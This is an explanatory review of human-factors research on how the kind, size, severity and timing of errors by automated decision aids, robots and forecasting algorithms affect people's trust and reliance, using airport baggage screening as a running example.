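# How the type and size of errors affect trust in automated decision aids

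## What trust in a decision aid is, and how its errors differ

An automated decision aid is a system that gives a person advice, an alarm, a forecast or a classification to use in a decision. Examples include collision warnings in cars and programs that predict how well a student will do at university. The person usually makes the final decision. All such aids make mistakes, and people can continue to trust an aid too much or respond by trusting it too little. *Trust in automation*, a review by Lee and See, gives examples of both. The crew of the cruise ship Royal Majesty did not intervene when an automated navigation system malfunctioned, and the ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Operators in some paper mills rejected automated controllers and so lost much of their potential benefit.

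Researchers disagree about which errors reduce trust in a decision aid the most, though few doubt that people lose trust in an aid that errs often enough. Airport security illustrates why they disagree.

Airport screeners look at X-ray images of cabin bags and decide which bags need a hand search. Software can now help them by recognising prohibited items from their shape. CASRA's *Report on Commercial AI Systems* (2023), a survey by a Swiss research centre for aviation security, covers ten companies that offer such software. Essentially all of the products detect guns and knives, and they usually mark the suspicious object with a coloured box on the screener's monitor. With many screening machines of this general kind, the screener makes the final security decision, according to ICAO, the United Nations agency for civil aviation. Certification of the technology is in its early years. In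 July 2026, the European Civil Aviation Conference (ECAC, 2026) had software from two developers on its public list of evaluated systems.

Suppose a bag arrives with a kitchen knife lying flat on top of some folded clothes. The knife's outline is clear, but the software draws no box around it. The screener sees the knife at once and stops the bag, so no harm follows. How much less will she trust the software over the next four hours she has to work with it?

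The software's miss may have reduced her trust more because the knife was easy to see. She might have forgiven it for missing a knife that stood on edge behind a laptop. The miss may also have had little effect, since she caught it. She might have minded more if the software had drawn a box around a harmless metal bag support and made her search the bag for nothing. If the software displayed a threat score from 0 to 100, a score of 2 for the bag with the knife might have shaken her trust more than a score of 45, although both were too low to produce a box. Results from published experiments conflict on each of these questions.

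### Trust, perceived accuracy and reliance

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "trust", which researchers have used for a belief, a feeling, an intention and an action. Lee and See treat it as an attitude, the expectation that an agent, human or machine, will help a person reach a goal when the outcome is uncertain and the person has something to lose. Researchers usually measure this attitude by asking people about it. In *Factors That Affect Trust and Reliance on an Automated Aid*, Sanchez (2006) put people in a simulated farm vehicle with an imperfect collision warning, then asked how much they trusted the warning system overall, on a scale from 1 ("not at all") to 7 ("completely"). Other researchers use longer questionnaires, such as the one in *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage* (2019), where participants rated twelve items, including "The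 system is reliable".

Perceived accuracy is narrower than trust. It is a person's estimate of how often the aid is right, which can differ from the aid's actual accuracy. Sanchez measured this too, by asking people to fill in the percentage in a statement that the system "was XX% reliable". In *How Accurate Does It Feel?* (2023), participants worked through 30 of a program's sentence classifications and then judged its performance.

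Reliance is the act of following the aid's advice, delegating to it or paying to use it. The 2019 baggage experiment measured it as the percentage of alarms after which the participant declared the bag unsafe and the percentage of "no target" messages after which the participant let the bag through. Specialists on alarms often call the first percentage compliance and keep the word reliance for the second, but reliance in the broad sense covers both, since in both cases people act on the aid's output. Sanchez's drivers could press the spacebar to check whether the warning system was right, and he counted each check as a sign that they were not relying on it.

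Trust can also be measured by how much people will pay to use an aid. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, asked people to bid for the use of an AI tool that draws diagrams. Each participant named the highest price she would pay for one attempt, and the computer then drew a price at random. If the price was no higher than her bid, she paid that price, used the tool, and received 50 cents if the diagram came out right. Otherwise she kept her money and got no attempt. Because her bid didn't affect the price drawn, she had no reason to bid anything except what the attempt was worth to her. Someone who expects success half the time and doesn't mind risk should bid 25 cents. A low bid may reflect something other than a low opinion of the tool, such as a dislike of gambling or doubts about the instructions, which participants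 wrote themselves.

These measures do not always change together. Lee and See adopt an account from social psychology in which beliefs shape attitudes, attitudes shape intentions, and intentions lead to behaviour only as far as circumstances allow. Perceived accuracy comes near the start of this chain, trust in the middle and reliance at the end, and other factors can intervene at each step. An operator may trust an automatic controller but have no time to switch it on, or may find that doing so takes more effort than it saves. Heavy workload makes people more likely to rely on an aid they doubt, while confidence in their own skill makes them less likely to use one they think well of. The screener with the kitchen knife may report on a questionnaire that her trust has dropped by two points and still search every bag marked with a box, because letting a weapon through could end her career.

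Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, also distinguish trust from reliance in a review of work on AI advice, and note that a person may have to rely on a system they trust little. They add that reliance is not good in itself. The quality of decisions depends on whether people accept the advice when it is right and reject it when it is wrong, and a high trust rating is no evidence that they do.

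Difficult cases can push trust and reliance in opposite directions, as *Transparent systems, opaque results* (Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg, 2025) explains before testing the idea on a simulated ship's collision-avoidance aid. People feel they need help with a hard problem, which gives them a reason to rely on the aid. But the aid also makes more errors on hard problems, and obvious errors lower trust. Which effect is stronger is an empirical question. An experiment that has people rate their trust at the end could therefore reach a different conclusion from one that counts their decisions, without either being wrong.

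### What can differ between one error and another

The simplest distinction is between a false alarm, in which the aid reports something that is not there, and a miss, in which it fails to report something that is. The unmarked kitchen knife is a miss, and a box around a metal bag support is a false alarm. CASRA lists long, pointed bag supports among the objects that such software mistakes for knives. Sanchez points out that false alarms are easier to notice than misses because each one comes with its own box or sound. Some errors combine both: Huegli, Chavaillaz and colleagues (2025), in *Effects of false alarms and miscues of decision support systems*, study the miscue, an alarm that marks a harmless object while the real target lies elsewhere in the same image.

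Errors also differ in how difficult the case is. An easy-task error is an error on a case that people find easy, like the knife on the clothes. Such a case may not be easy for the machine. In a CASRA survey, companies said that their baggage-screening software does worse when objects lie on top of one another or an item sits at an awkward angle, as human screeners do. But the survey also suggests that the software probably needs less contrast than a person to detect an item, so a knife that looks faint to a screener may not be a great problem for the machine.

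Error size is the numerical distance between the aid's output and the right answer. If a forecast puts tomorrow's temperature at 12 degrees and the day reaches 15, the error is three degrees. An aid that only draws boxes has no such scale, so every missed knife is an error of the same size. Errors can differ in size if the aid displays a number, such as a confidence score, which most of the baggage products can supply but few show by default. If the right threat score for a bag with a knife is 100, a score of 2 is an error of 98 points and a score of 45 is an error of 55.

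People easily confuse an error's size with its severity, which is how harmful its consequences are, or how harmful someone judges them to be. Engineers have classified failures by severity for decades, and *Understanding and Resolving Failures in Human-Robot Interaction*, a review of robot failures, describes one such scheme. A forecast that is two degrees too warm can leave a road ungritted on the night it freezes, while a forecast that is ten degrees out in July may do no harm. Severity also depends on the setting. A missed threat usually looks worse than a false alarm, but Sanchez gives the example of a false alarm that leads to a civilian airliner being shot down.

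The last property is whether the error changed the result. A harmless error is a visible error that does not worsen the final result. Such errors are possible because a person can detect, understand and correct an aid's error before it affects the outcome, a process McBride, Rogers and Fisk call error management. Sanchez distinguishes an automation error, where the aid gives wrong support, from a system error, where the person and the aid together produce the wrong outcome. The missed kitchen knife was only an automation error. It turned out to be harmless, although most people would call missing a knife a severe error.

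So one unmarked knife is a miss on an easy case, large if the software displayed a very low score, severe in its possible consequences and harmless in its actual ones. This overlap makes it hard to tell which property reduced trust. An experimenter who wants to vary only difficulty might keep the aid's miss but replace the flat knife with one on edge behind a laptop. Participants would then overlook the knife more often, so errors that used to be harmless would become harmful. Unless she revealed the right answer after each bag, many participants would also never learn that the aid had made a mistake, and a mistake that nobody notices can hardly reduce trust. If trust fell more after the easy misses, the cause may be that they were easy or that people noticed them. Revealing the answers would make the hard misses known too, but they would still cause harm more often than the easy ones.

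Sanchez describes an experiment on an aid that showed drivers when it was safe to overtake. The researchers wanted to compare an aid prone to false alarms with one that gave none and missed a few opportunities instead. But the first aid was right about 70 per cent of the time and the second about 90 per cent, so any difference in how drivers behaved could have come from the type of error or the number of errors.

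### Equal reliability, different errors

An aid's reliability is the share of cases in which it is actually right. Manufacturers and experimenters quote this figure most readily, but it leaves out a good deal. Suppose that 20 of 100 bags contain a knife, and that two aids each judge 90 of the bags correctly.

| | Aid A | Aid B |
|---|---|---|
| Knives marked | 10 of 20 | 20 of 20 |
| Knives missed | 10 | 0 |
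| Harmless bags marked | 0 of 80 | 10 of 80 |
| Total errors | 10 | 10 |
| Right when it marks a bag | 10 of 10 | 20 of 30 |
| Right when it marks nothing | 80 of 90 | 70 of 70 |

A screener who works with aid A can believe every box but should look hard at every bag without one. With aid B, she can trust that a bag without a box contains no knife but should check every box. If the airport counts a needless search as one unit of harm and a missed knife as 100, A's ten errors add up to 1,000 units and B's to 10. It can therefore be rational to trust two equally reliable aids to different degrees. The table also leaves out how hard the missed knives were to see and when the errors occurred. A's ten missed knives could all lie flat in half-empty bags, where they are easy to see, or all stand on edge behind laptops, where they are hard to see. Sanchez illustrates the difference in timing with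 two systems that are each right in seven of ten cases but make their three mistakes at different points in the sequence.

Some experiments hold a decision aid's reliability constant and vary only the kind of errors it makes. Huegli and colleagues gave professional screeners a simulated explosives detector and 534 test images, 64 of which contained a bomb. The detector missed 16 of the bombs and raised 32 wrong alarms on the other 470 images, so it made 48 errors and was 91 per cent reliable for every screener. The groups differed only in where the wrong alarms fell: on bags with nothing prohibited in them, on bags that contained a gun or a knife elsewhere in the image, or half on each. *How Accurate Does It Feel?* does the same with difficulty, using classifiers that were all 73 per cent accurate but made their mistakes on different kinds of sentence.

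Designs like these can test whether people respond only to the number of errors or also to their kind. If only the number matters, people should trust equally reliable aids equally, whatever the errors look like. If trust differs instead, further experiments can test which property of the errors makes the difference and whether it affects ratings, estimates and behaviour alike.

Research on how errors affect trust began in process control, where people supervised simulated industrial plants and an error often meant that a quantity was slightly or badly wrong. Studies of alarms added the contrast between false alarms and misses, and studies of forecasting added advice that people could pay for or refuse. Machine learning then produced aids that fail on cases any person would get right, which led researchers to focus on the difficulty of the case.

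## The view that larger and more harmful errors cost more trust

A large or harmful error seems bound to damage trust more than a small or trivial one, if only because of the harm the next error might do. Lee and See describe a tradition in which trust comes from an expected-value calculation, where people estimate how likely each outcome is and what they would gain or lose from it. Because a missed weapon is far more harmful than a needless search, a severe error can make a baggage screener less willing to depend on her software even if she still thinks it is 99 per cent accurate.

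A large error may also be stronger evidence of a fault than a small one. A thermometer that reads one degree too high probably needs adjusting, but if it reads 40 degrees too high, it is broken and its later readings could be wrong by any amount.

Lee and See think calculation explains only part of trust, which they regard as ultimately an emotional response. They cite gambling experiments by Bechara and colleagues, who measured skin conductance as a physical sign of emotion. Healthy people reacted strongly to a large loss, but patients with damage to the prefrontal cortex did not. If trust in machines has a similar emotional basis, an alarming error should reduce trust more than an unalarming one, even when both imply the same accuracy.

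### Faults in a simulated pasteurisation plant

In a 1992 experiment with Moray, Lee had already studied how faults affect trust. Participants supervised a simulated, semi-automatic pasteurisation plant and could leave its controllers on automatic or take over by hand. The plant was a microworld, a simplified version of a real system that keeps its essential elements. Lee and Moray introduced faults of different sizes and tracked how the participants' trust changed, along with how they chose to run the plant.

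They then fitted a regression model to identify what caused trust to change, and a "trust transfer function" to describe how the changes developed over time. A transfer function is useful here because trust at any moment depends partly on trust a moment earlier. A simple invented example shows how such a function works:

trust now = 0.8 × trust before + 2 − 0.1 × fault size

In a hypothetical example, trust runs from 0 to 10, and fault size is the percentage by which a pump falls short of its target. Without faults, trust settles at 10. A 20 per cent shortfall on one trial lowers it to 8, and it recovers to 8.4 and then 8.7 over the next two fault-free trials. A 40 per cent shortfall lowers it to 6. Trust takes seven fault-free trials to return to within half a point of 10 after the smaller fault, and ten after the larger one. Doubling the fault therefore doubles the initial loss but adds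 only three trials to the recovery. The example assumes that every percentage point of shortfall reduces trust by the same amount. Under diminishing sensitivity, each further point would reduce trust by less than the one before.

Reichenbach, Onnasch and Manzey (2010), in *Misuse of automation*, cite Lee and Moray's experiment as evidence that a single failure can considerably reduce operators' trust. They say their own finding of a slow recovery is consistent with that experiment.

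Lee and Moray proposed that operators' choice between automatic and manual control depends on their trust in the automatic controllers and their confidence in their own ability to run the plant. Suppose an operator rates her trust at 9 and her own skill at 6. A fault that lowers her trust to 7 may not change what she does, because she still trusts the controller more than herself. A larger fault that lowers it to 5 may lead her to switch to manual. Her behaviour would then reflect only the larger fault, even though both would lower her trust ratings.

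A simulated process plant is useful for studying error size because engineers can express a fault in physical units, but it is less useful for studying severity because its errors harm no one. Researchers who wanted to vary how much harm an error does have mostly used robots.

### A home robot and a kitchen fire

Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues (2017), in *How the Timing and Magnitude of Robot Errors Influence Peoples’ Trust*, used an illustrated story about a household robot called Jace. They varied the severity of its errors, although the title refers to magnitude. In a preliminary study, 50 people had rated 20 possible robot errors from 1 (small) to 7 (big). *The impact of peoples’ personal dispositions and personalities on their trust* (Rossi, Dautenhahn and colleagues, 2018) gives the averages. Charging a phone by putting it in the toaster scored 6.18, revealing the owner's private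 information to a visitor scored 6.12, and fetching the wrong puzzle piece scored 2.56. Physical danger was clearly not the only thing that affected the ratings, since bringing a dishwasher tablet instead of a painkiller scored 5.28, lower than putting leftover food in the washing machine.

For the main experiment, Rossi and colleagues recruited 200 people online and analysed the answers of the 154 who had paid enough attention to the story. Each participant followed Jace through ten tasks. In one group, Jace made no errors. In the other four, it made errors in the first three and last three tasks, so its reliability was 40 per cent in each. The errors in these four groups were all severe, all trivial, severe at the start and trivial at the end, or trivial at the start and severe at the end.

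The story ended with a fire in the participant's kitchen. Participants could leave the fire to the robot Jace, fight it alone, fight it with Jace, or leave the house with Jace and call the fire brigade.

Their choices differed between the groups (χ² = 32.91 on 12 degrees of freedom, p = .001). Rossi and colleagues calculated a residual for each choice in each group, which measures how far the number of people who made that choice was above or below the number expected if the group made no difference. Values beyond about 2 in either direction are unlikely to be chance. The residual for tackling the fire alone because they did not trust Jace was −3.5 after a flawless performance, 0.0 after six trivial errors and 2.7 after six severe ones. The mixed groups fell in between, at 0.6 and 0.8.

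That pattern is good evidence for the severity view, because people who had seen the same number of errors reacted differently to them. But people who saw only severe errors left the fire entirely to Jace about as often as expected (residual 0.4). They chose teamwork less often than expected (residual −2.4). Severe errors seem to have moved people from working with Jace to working without it.

The overall test also includes the flawless group, so some of the association reflects the difference between errors and no errors. People may also have learned more from the severe errors about how Jace would handle a fire. A robot that puts a phone in a toaster has shown poor judgement about this kind of danger, whereas bringing an orange instead of coffee is little evidence of how it would handle one. An experimenter could separate harm from relevance by using only severe errors that have nothing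 to do with fire, such as the leaked secret. The orange is also a doubtful example of a trivial error. Both papers use it as one, although the 50 raters had given it an average of 4.04, in the middle of the scale.

People may also behave differently in a real emergency than in a story. Rossi and colleagues describe an evacuation experiment by Robinette and colleagues with artificial smoke and a working smoke detector. Every participant followed the robot, even though it had behaved erratically before. Some believed the emergency was staged, so their behaviour doesn't prove that they trusted the robot.

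Other robot studies had results similar to those for the kitchen fire. *Oops, I Did It Again (But I Know It)* (Tabatabaei, Kostakos and Johal, 2026) cites an experiment by Garcia and colleagues on moving robots, in which intruding on someone's personal space reduced trust more than stopping abruptly or turning a corner badly. Trust may also be harder to repair after a severe error. Correia and colleagues found that a social robot's explanations for its error were largely ineffective when the error had serious consequences.

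### One false alarm in fourteen images

Freel, Pias and colleagues (2025), in *How Misclassification Severity and Timing Influence User Trust in AI Image Classification*, tested severity with an aid much closer to the screener's software. Their 364 participants worked with an AI image classifier. Some imagined they were military operators on a battlefield, reviewing what the classifier had flagged. The others imagined moderating social media for children aged 13 to 17. For each of 14 images, participants said whether they agreed with the classifier's label and then learned the right answer.

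The classifier made either one false alarm or no errors. The false alarm came on the first image, on the last, or at a random point in between. Combining two contexts, two levels of severity and four timings (including no error) gave 16 groups of about 23 people each.

To set the severity, Freel and colleagues had asked a separate panel of 117 people to judge 30 candidate images. Panel members marked each possible error as highly severe (1) or not severe (−1). Errors with a positive average were treated as high-severity and those with a negative average as low-severity. After the last image, participants in the main experiment rated 12 statements about the classifier on a scale from 1 to 5. Their average trust was as follows.

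| | Error on first image | Error on last image | Error in between | No error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| High severity | 2.98 | 2.72 | 3.05 | 3.40 |
| Low severity | 3.24 | 3.30 | 3.27 | 3.26 |

Overall, trust averaged 3.03 in the high-severity groups and 3.27 in the low-severity groups. These averages understate the effect of severity because they include people who saw no error. Freel and colleagues had assigned those people to a severity level too, but it could not affect them. Without them, the averages are about 2.92 and 3.27 if the groups are treated as equal in size, which widens the gap from 0.24 to 0.35 points.

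As the lower row of the table shows, people who saw a minor false alarm, wherever it came, trusted the classifier about as much as people who saw it perform perfectly. This counts against the idea that all noticeable errors reduce trust by about the same amount. One participant who had seen a severe error wrote: "It 'only' made one mistake, but it was a really big one."

The published statistics need some care, though. For the effect of severity, Freel and colleagues report an F of 4.28 on 1 and 348 degrees of freedom, and a partial eta squared of 0.04. F compares the difference between groups with the ordinary variation within them. Partial eta squared is the share of variation that a factor explains after setting aside what the other factors explain, and it follows directly from F:

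4.28 ÷ (4.28 + 348) = 0.012

The effect size implied by the reported F is less than a third of the printed effect size, so severity would account for about 1 per cent of the variation in trust instead of 4 per cent.

The printed 0.04, however, fits the averages. Given the spread of the ratings, a gap of 0.24 points between two sets of about 182 people should produce an F of around 14, and 14 ÷ (14 + 348) is 0.04. The printed F is therefore probably the figure that doesn't fit. Depending on its settings, statistical software can test "severity" either across the whole sample or within a single reference group, such as military participants whose error came first, and the printed F may come from the second kind of test. The sum of squares for the intercept in the same analysis, which reflects how many people the baseline average covers, suggests that it does. That sum is 194.56, which about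 23 people with an average rating of 2.9 would produce, whereas all 364 participants would produce more than 3,500.

If that explanation is right, the evidence that severe errors reduce trust more is stronger than the reported test suggests. The evidence about context is weaker. Freel and colleagues found significant drops only in the military context, where trust after a severe error on the last image was 0.85 points lower than in the matching group with no error (p = .0003). In the social media context, the same drop was 0.55 points and not significant (p = .34). They conclude that high stakes make people less forgiving of severe errors.

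However, the social media drop of 0.55 on a five-point scale is not small. It missed significance because of the correction for multiple comparisons. Sixteen groups form 120 pairs, and a Bonferroni correction for all of them multiplies every p-value by 120. Before such a correction, the drop would have had a p-value of about .003. The drops in the two contexts differ by only 0.30 points, which is well within chance for groups of 23. A direct test found no significant interaction between severity and context (F = 0.88, p = .35), though it may have compared only a few groups. The results fit either a larger effect in the military context or the same effect in both.

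This experiment therefore supports only one sense of the claim that trust falls further when more is at stake. Within a given job, a severe error reduced trust more than a minor one. It is still unclear whether the same error reduces trust more in a dangerous job than in a safer one.

The feedback in the study by Freel and colleagues could have exaggerated the effect of severity. The sample in the appendix is a notice that the AI was wrong, followed by the comment "This is a very minor misclassification." If participants saw similar comments after errors in the experiment itself, the researchers had partly told them how seriously to take each one. A screener who finds a knife that her software missed has to judge for herself how serious the error is.

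The other feature is the trust questionnaire, in which three of the 12 statements concern risk, for example "It is risky to interact with" the device. A severe error might lower the trust score by raising perceived risk alone, but the severe errors here probably had a broader effect. If the score is a plain average of the 12 answers, the three risk answers would have to move by about 1.4 points each, a large shift on a five-point scale, to produce the whole gap of 0.35.

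### Early errors and late errors

In this experiment, timing affected trust only when the error was severe. Trust averaged 2.98 when the severe error came first, 3.05 when it came somewhere in the middle and 2.72 when it came last. Freel and colleagues suggest that people gave the most weight to what they saw last. They also point out that a late error leaves no time to repair trust. Participants who saw the error on the first image then saw 13 correct answers, while those who saw it on the last image went straight to the questionnaire. One social media participant described changing their mind from "bad AI tool" to "surprisingly really good AI tool" after an early mistake.

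The evidence for the opposite is very thin. In their 2017 paper, Rossi and colleagues suggest that people were more inclined to distrust Jace when the severe errors came at the beginning, and Freel and colleagues cite it as evidence that early errors can matter more. But in their 2018 account of the same experiment, Rossi and colleagues say that the tendency was not statistically significant. The residuals for tackling the fire alone were 0.6 with the severe errors first and 0.8 with the severe errors last, which is almost no difference and is in the other direction. The trend came from the few people who left the fire entirely to Jace, and there were slightly more of them when the severe errors came last.

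The two experiments also tested different things. Rossi's team varied the order of severe and trivial errors, while Freel's team varied how much correct work followed a single error. In Rossi's experiment, every group that saw Jace make errors saw three of them just before the fire, so even people who had seen the severe errors first had no run of good performance at the end to reassure them.

Luebbers and colleagues, cited by Freel and colleagues, also found this late effect in an experiment with a robot. Trust and perceived competence dropped more when the robot failed at the end of a task than when it failed early or midway. In experiments on severity, then, a rating taken seconds after a severe error measures the reaction at its strongest. The screener whose software missed a knife in her first hour will have seen it check hundreds more bags by the end of her shift, and the experiments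 with a late error do not show how much of the initial loss of trust would remain by then.

### First failures and later ones

Reichenbach and colleagues followed trust over a longer period. They trained 88 engineering students to supervise the simulated life-support system of a spacecraft. When part of the system failed, an automated aid offered a diagnosis, which the students could check against tank levels, flow rates and other readings before accepting it. The students knew the aid was highly reliable but not perfect.

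Two of the four groups, each with about 22 people, worked with the aid for two hours, during which it diagnosed 20 faults correctly and then got one wrong. For one of these groups, the aid had also been wrong about the first fault. The students rated how trustworthy the aid was on a ten-point scale before each half-hour block and again at the end.

In the group without an early failure, trust rose over the first three blocks, then fell sharply after the wrong diagnosis at the end, to slightly below its starting level. In the other group, trust dropped sharply after the initial failure, and it took about 20 correct diagnoses to make up for the loss. The second failure lowered trust again, but by less than the first.

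Each of these failures was a wrong diagnosis from the same aid, so a person's history with the aid changed how much trust they lost after an error, even though the experimenters did not deliberately vary its severity. Perhaps those who had already seen a failure had less trust left to lose, or learned nothing new from the second one. Tabatabaei and colleagues cite a similar result from Nesset and colleagues, who found that trust in a robot declined most steeply after its first failure. An experimenter who shows everyone a large error first and a small one second could therefore mistake an effect of order for a strong effect of error size.

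Students who had seen the early failure slowly regained their trust in the aid, but they kept checking its diagnoses almost completely. They looked at 97.4 per cent of the relevant readings on average, compared with 92.0 per cent in the group without an early failure. Across all four groups, 2 of the 44 students who had seen an earlier failure accepted the wrong diagnosis at the end, compared with 9 of the 44 who had not. Reichenbach and colleagues conclude that a failure has a more lasting effect on what people do than on how much trust they report.

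The effect of an error on trust can also depend on how severe the previous error was. Tabatabaei and colleagues had 54 people solve six tangram puzzles with a physical robot, which failed during the second, fourth and sixth. It froze for 15 seconds, put a piece in the wrong place, or closed its gripper on nothing and carried on as if it were holding the piece. None of these failures could hurt anyone or break anything, so severity meant disruption to the task. The severity of the current failure and of the one before it both affected how much people trusted the robot. Tabatabaei and colleagues also cite psychological research from outside robotics indicating that a severe event can do more damage when it follows a milder one. One explanation, from expectancy violation theory, is that people react more strongly to an event that departs from what they expected, and a mild failure may lead them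 to expect more mild failures. Trust and perceived intelligence fell less when the robot repeated the same failure all three times than when it failed in three different ways.

Some repeated errors barely reduce trust in the end. *Do Mistakes Matter?* (2024) reports an experiment on robots that help people with physical care, including one that assisted with bathing. Ratings of the bathing robot's reliability and technical competence fell when it began to make mistakes, then rose almost to their original level although the mistakes continued. The paper suggests that people may have found these errors less severe than those of a feeding robot in the same study, but it does not establish the cause. People may instead have discovered that the errors did them no harm, or got used to them.

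When an aid's reliability changes gradually, its past performance can outweigh its current performance in determining trust. In *Trust with increasing and decreasing reliability*, Rittenberg, Holland and colleagues asked people to decide which colour dominated an image, with an aid that recommended an answer. Over 300 trials, the aid's reliability fell from 100 to 50 per cent for one group and rose from 50 to 100 per cent for another. Trust declined in both groups, even though the second group's aid became perfect. That aid had started out no better than chance, since there were only two colours to choose from. In a second experiment, the aid improved from 70 to 100 per cent, and trust rose.

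Holland, Perry and Neyedli (2024) repeated the first experiment with 80 people in *Calibrating Trust, Reliance and Dependence in Variable-Reliability Automation* and did not find the decline. The main change was that participants gave their own answer before seeing the aid's. Trust hardly changed in either group. As the trials went on, participants with the improving aid tended to switch to its answer slightly more often, and those with the worsening aid slightly less often. Neither trend was significant alone, but the difference between them was.

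Holland and colleagues suspect that participants lacked enough feedback to judge their own performance. The images were 51 per cent one colour and 49 per cent the other, so participants could see when the aid disagreed with them but could rarely be certain that it was wrong. Someone who gets 70 per cent of such images right will disagree with a coin toss on 50 per cent of trials and with a perfect aid on 30 per cent, so even an improvement from useless to perfect would seem modest to her. This may be why trust stayed flat in the second study, but it does not explain why trust in the improving aid fell in the first.

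## The view that being wrong matters more than how wrong

People choosing between decision aids often have to weigh the size of errors against their frequency. In most experiments on severity, nobody had to do this, because everyone who saw errors saw the same number of them. For example, one temperature forecasting program may be off by one degree every day, while another is exactly right for eight days and off by nine degrees on the ninth. Berkeley Dietvorst, a researcher at the University of Chicago's business school, argues that many people would prefer the second program because they care more about whether a forecast is wrong than about how wrong it is.

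### How the penalty grows with the error

The explanation he offers is diminishing sensitivity, the idea that each further unit of error matters less. Dietvorst (2025), in *Understanding People’s Preferences for Predictions*, illustrates it with a formula for the penalty that a person attaches to an error:

P(e) = e^a

Here *e* is the size of the error, and the exponent *a* describes how fast the person's dissatisfaction grows with it. If *a* is 1, dissatisfaction is proportional to the error, so an error of 4 is four times as bad as an error of 1. If *a* is above 1, each further unit of error adds more dissatisfaction than the last, and with *a* = 2 an error of 4 is 16 times as bad. Diminishing sensitivity means that *a* lies between 0 and 1. With *a* = 0.5, dissatisfaction grows with the square root of the error, so an error of 4 is only twice as bad. As *a* approaches 0, the person stops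 distinguishing between errors and only cares whether the prediction was perfect.

The table applies this to the two temperature programs over nine days.

| | a = 0.5 | a = 1 | a = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One error of 9, eight perfect forecasts | 3 | 9 | 81 |
| Nine errors of 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 |

Both programs are off by one degree on average. Someone with *a* = 2 would much prefer the nine small errors, someone with *a* = 0.5 would prefer the single large one, and someone with *a* = 1 would have no preference.

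If *a* is above 0, a single large error reduces trust more than a single small one. For example, the threat scores of 2 and 45 for the bag with the kitchen knife are errors of 98 and 55 points. With *a* = 0.5, the losses of trust are about 9.9 and 7.4, so the score of 2 does about a third more damage. With *a* = 2, it does more than three times as much damage as the score of 45. An experimenter who shows people either one large error or one small one therefore cannot refute diminishing sensitivity by finding that the large one reduces trust more. She has to make people weigh the size of errors against their frequency, or measure how much each extra unit of error adds to the loss of trust.

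The value of *a* also matters to people who build forecasting aids. Standard statistical methods usually minimise squared error, which amounts to assuming that *a* is 2. A model built this way will make many small errors to avoid a large one, but its users may prefer one large error to many small ones.

### Rejecting the best available forecast

Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2014) called people's reluctance to use forecasting formulas that outperform human forecasters "algorithm aversion". Seeing a formula make a mistake can cause this reluctance, and the size of the mistake matters. *Understanding Algorithm Aversion* describes experiments in which people chose between an AI and a human forecaster after hearing about a previous error. Their aversion to the AI disappeared as its error became smaller. But the size of the error does not explain why people reject an algorithm when they know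 its errors are smaller than their own.

In *People Reject Algorithms in Uncertain Decision Domains*, Dietvorst and Bharti (2020) proposed that people reject algorithms in these domains because they have diminishing sensitivity to error, and tested this in nine studies with 4,820 participants. They start from the fact that some outcomes are impossible to forecast exactly. For example, next quarter's demand for a product depends partly on events that have not happened yet, so even the best possible algorithm will usually be somewhat wrong.

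Suppose such an algorithm is off by 2 every time. A manager believes her own forecasts are exactly right one time in three and off by 4 otherwise. She accepts that her average error is larger, at 2.7 compared with the algorithm's 2. But if her *a* is 0.5, the algorithm's penalty is the square root of 2, or 1.41, while her own averages 1.33, so she prefers her own judgement. If demand were easy to predict and the algorithm were always exactly right, she would have no reason to refuse it.

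According to Chicago Booth, Dietvorst's business school, participants in Dietvorst's research chose between their own predictions and those of an algorithm that always followed the best possible strategy. The more uncertain the task, the more often they chose their own predictions, even when they recognised that the algorithm did better on average. In another experiment, participants paid more to upgrade to a model with a better chance of a perfect forecast than to models with the same average performance and expected earnings.

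Diminishing sensitivity can produce this rejection only if the manager also believes that she is more likely than the algorithm to be exactly right, as the participants believed about themselves. They may well have been too optimistic, because the algorithm was already using the best strategy available. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst (2020) cites Einhorn's older proposal that people assume algorithms will err but think humans can be perfect, which would explain such optimism.

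If the explanation is right, better forecasts will not make people accept algorithms for uncertain tasks. The Association for Psychological Science's *A Cloudy Future* quotes Dietvorst and Bharti's conclusion that persuading people is "not a case of waiting until technology improves". Better software may bring forecasts closer to the limit of what anyone can predict, but even at that limit an algorithm will disappoint people who want a perfect answer.

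### Predicting the likeliest outcome

In his 2025 paper, Dietvorst reports 16 further studies, mostly with groups of about 250 or 500 online workers. In nine of them, he examined which single number people give, choose or rate highly as a prediction when they know the range of possible outcomes.

One group saw 35 flowers, each with zero to five spotted petals, and predicted the number of spotted petals on the next flower. The mean was 3.2, the median was 4 and the mode, the most common number, was 5. Someone who weighs each possible error by its probability should choose the prediction with the lowest expected penalty, which depends on her *a*. That prediction is the mean when *a* = 2 and the median when *a* = 1. The median remains the best choice until *a* falls to about 0.22, where the best choice switches to the mode.

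Sixty-eight per cent of participants answered within half a petal of the mode. People showed the same tendency when predicting the next star rating of a phone charger (63 per cent) and, less strongly, the departure time of a flight (41 per cent). In another study, participants saw that most of an office worker's colleagues bought lunch either every day or not at all in a five-day week, and then predicted how often the worker would buy it. Sixty-one per cent chose a number close to one of these extremes, although a prediction in the middle would have ruled out the largest errors.

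Confusion does not seem to explain this. In the two studies that included a short test of number skills, people with higher scores were more likely to choose a mode. The effort of calculating a mean does not seem to explain it either, because people made the same choice when Dietvorst did the calculation for them. In a version of the flower task, participants chose among three models, which predicted the mean, the median and the mode. The model that predicted the mode was chosen by 61 per cent of participants, and the one that predicted the mean by 13 per cent.

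People also avoided predictions that could not come true. When a restaurant reviewer had only given whole stars, 95 per cent of participants predicted a whole number. When all the reviewer's past ratings had ended in a half, 86 per cent predicted a rating that ended in a half. Diminishing sensitivity implies this behaviour, because the first unit of error bothers people most, and only a prediction that could be exactly right has a chance of avoiding it.

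### The first unit of error and the rest

Dietvorst measured the penalty more directly in Study 2a. Participants imagined predicting that a flower would have five spotted petals, then finding that it had five, four, three, two, one or none. For each outcome, they rated on a nine-point scale how happy they would be with their performance. The average rating was 2.30 points lower for a prediction that was off by one than for a perfect one, and no further petal of error lowered it by more than 0.95 points.

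Among the 193 people who answered the comprehension questions correctly, the average rating, with the scale's neutral midpoint set to 0, fell from 3.21 for a perfect prediction to 0.69, −0.36, −1.03, −1.60 and −2.11 as the error grew from one to five. An error of five therefore lowered the average rating by 5.32 points, about twice the 2.52 points for an error of one. All five losses are nearly proportional to the size of the error raised to a power slightly below 0.5.

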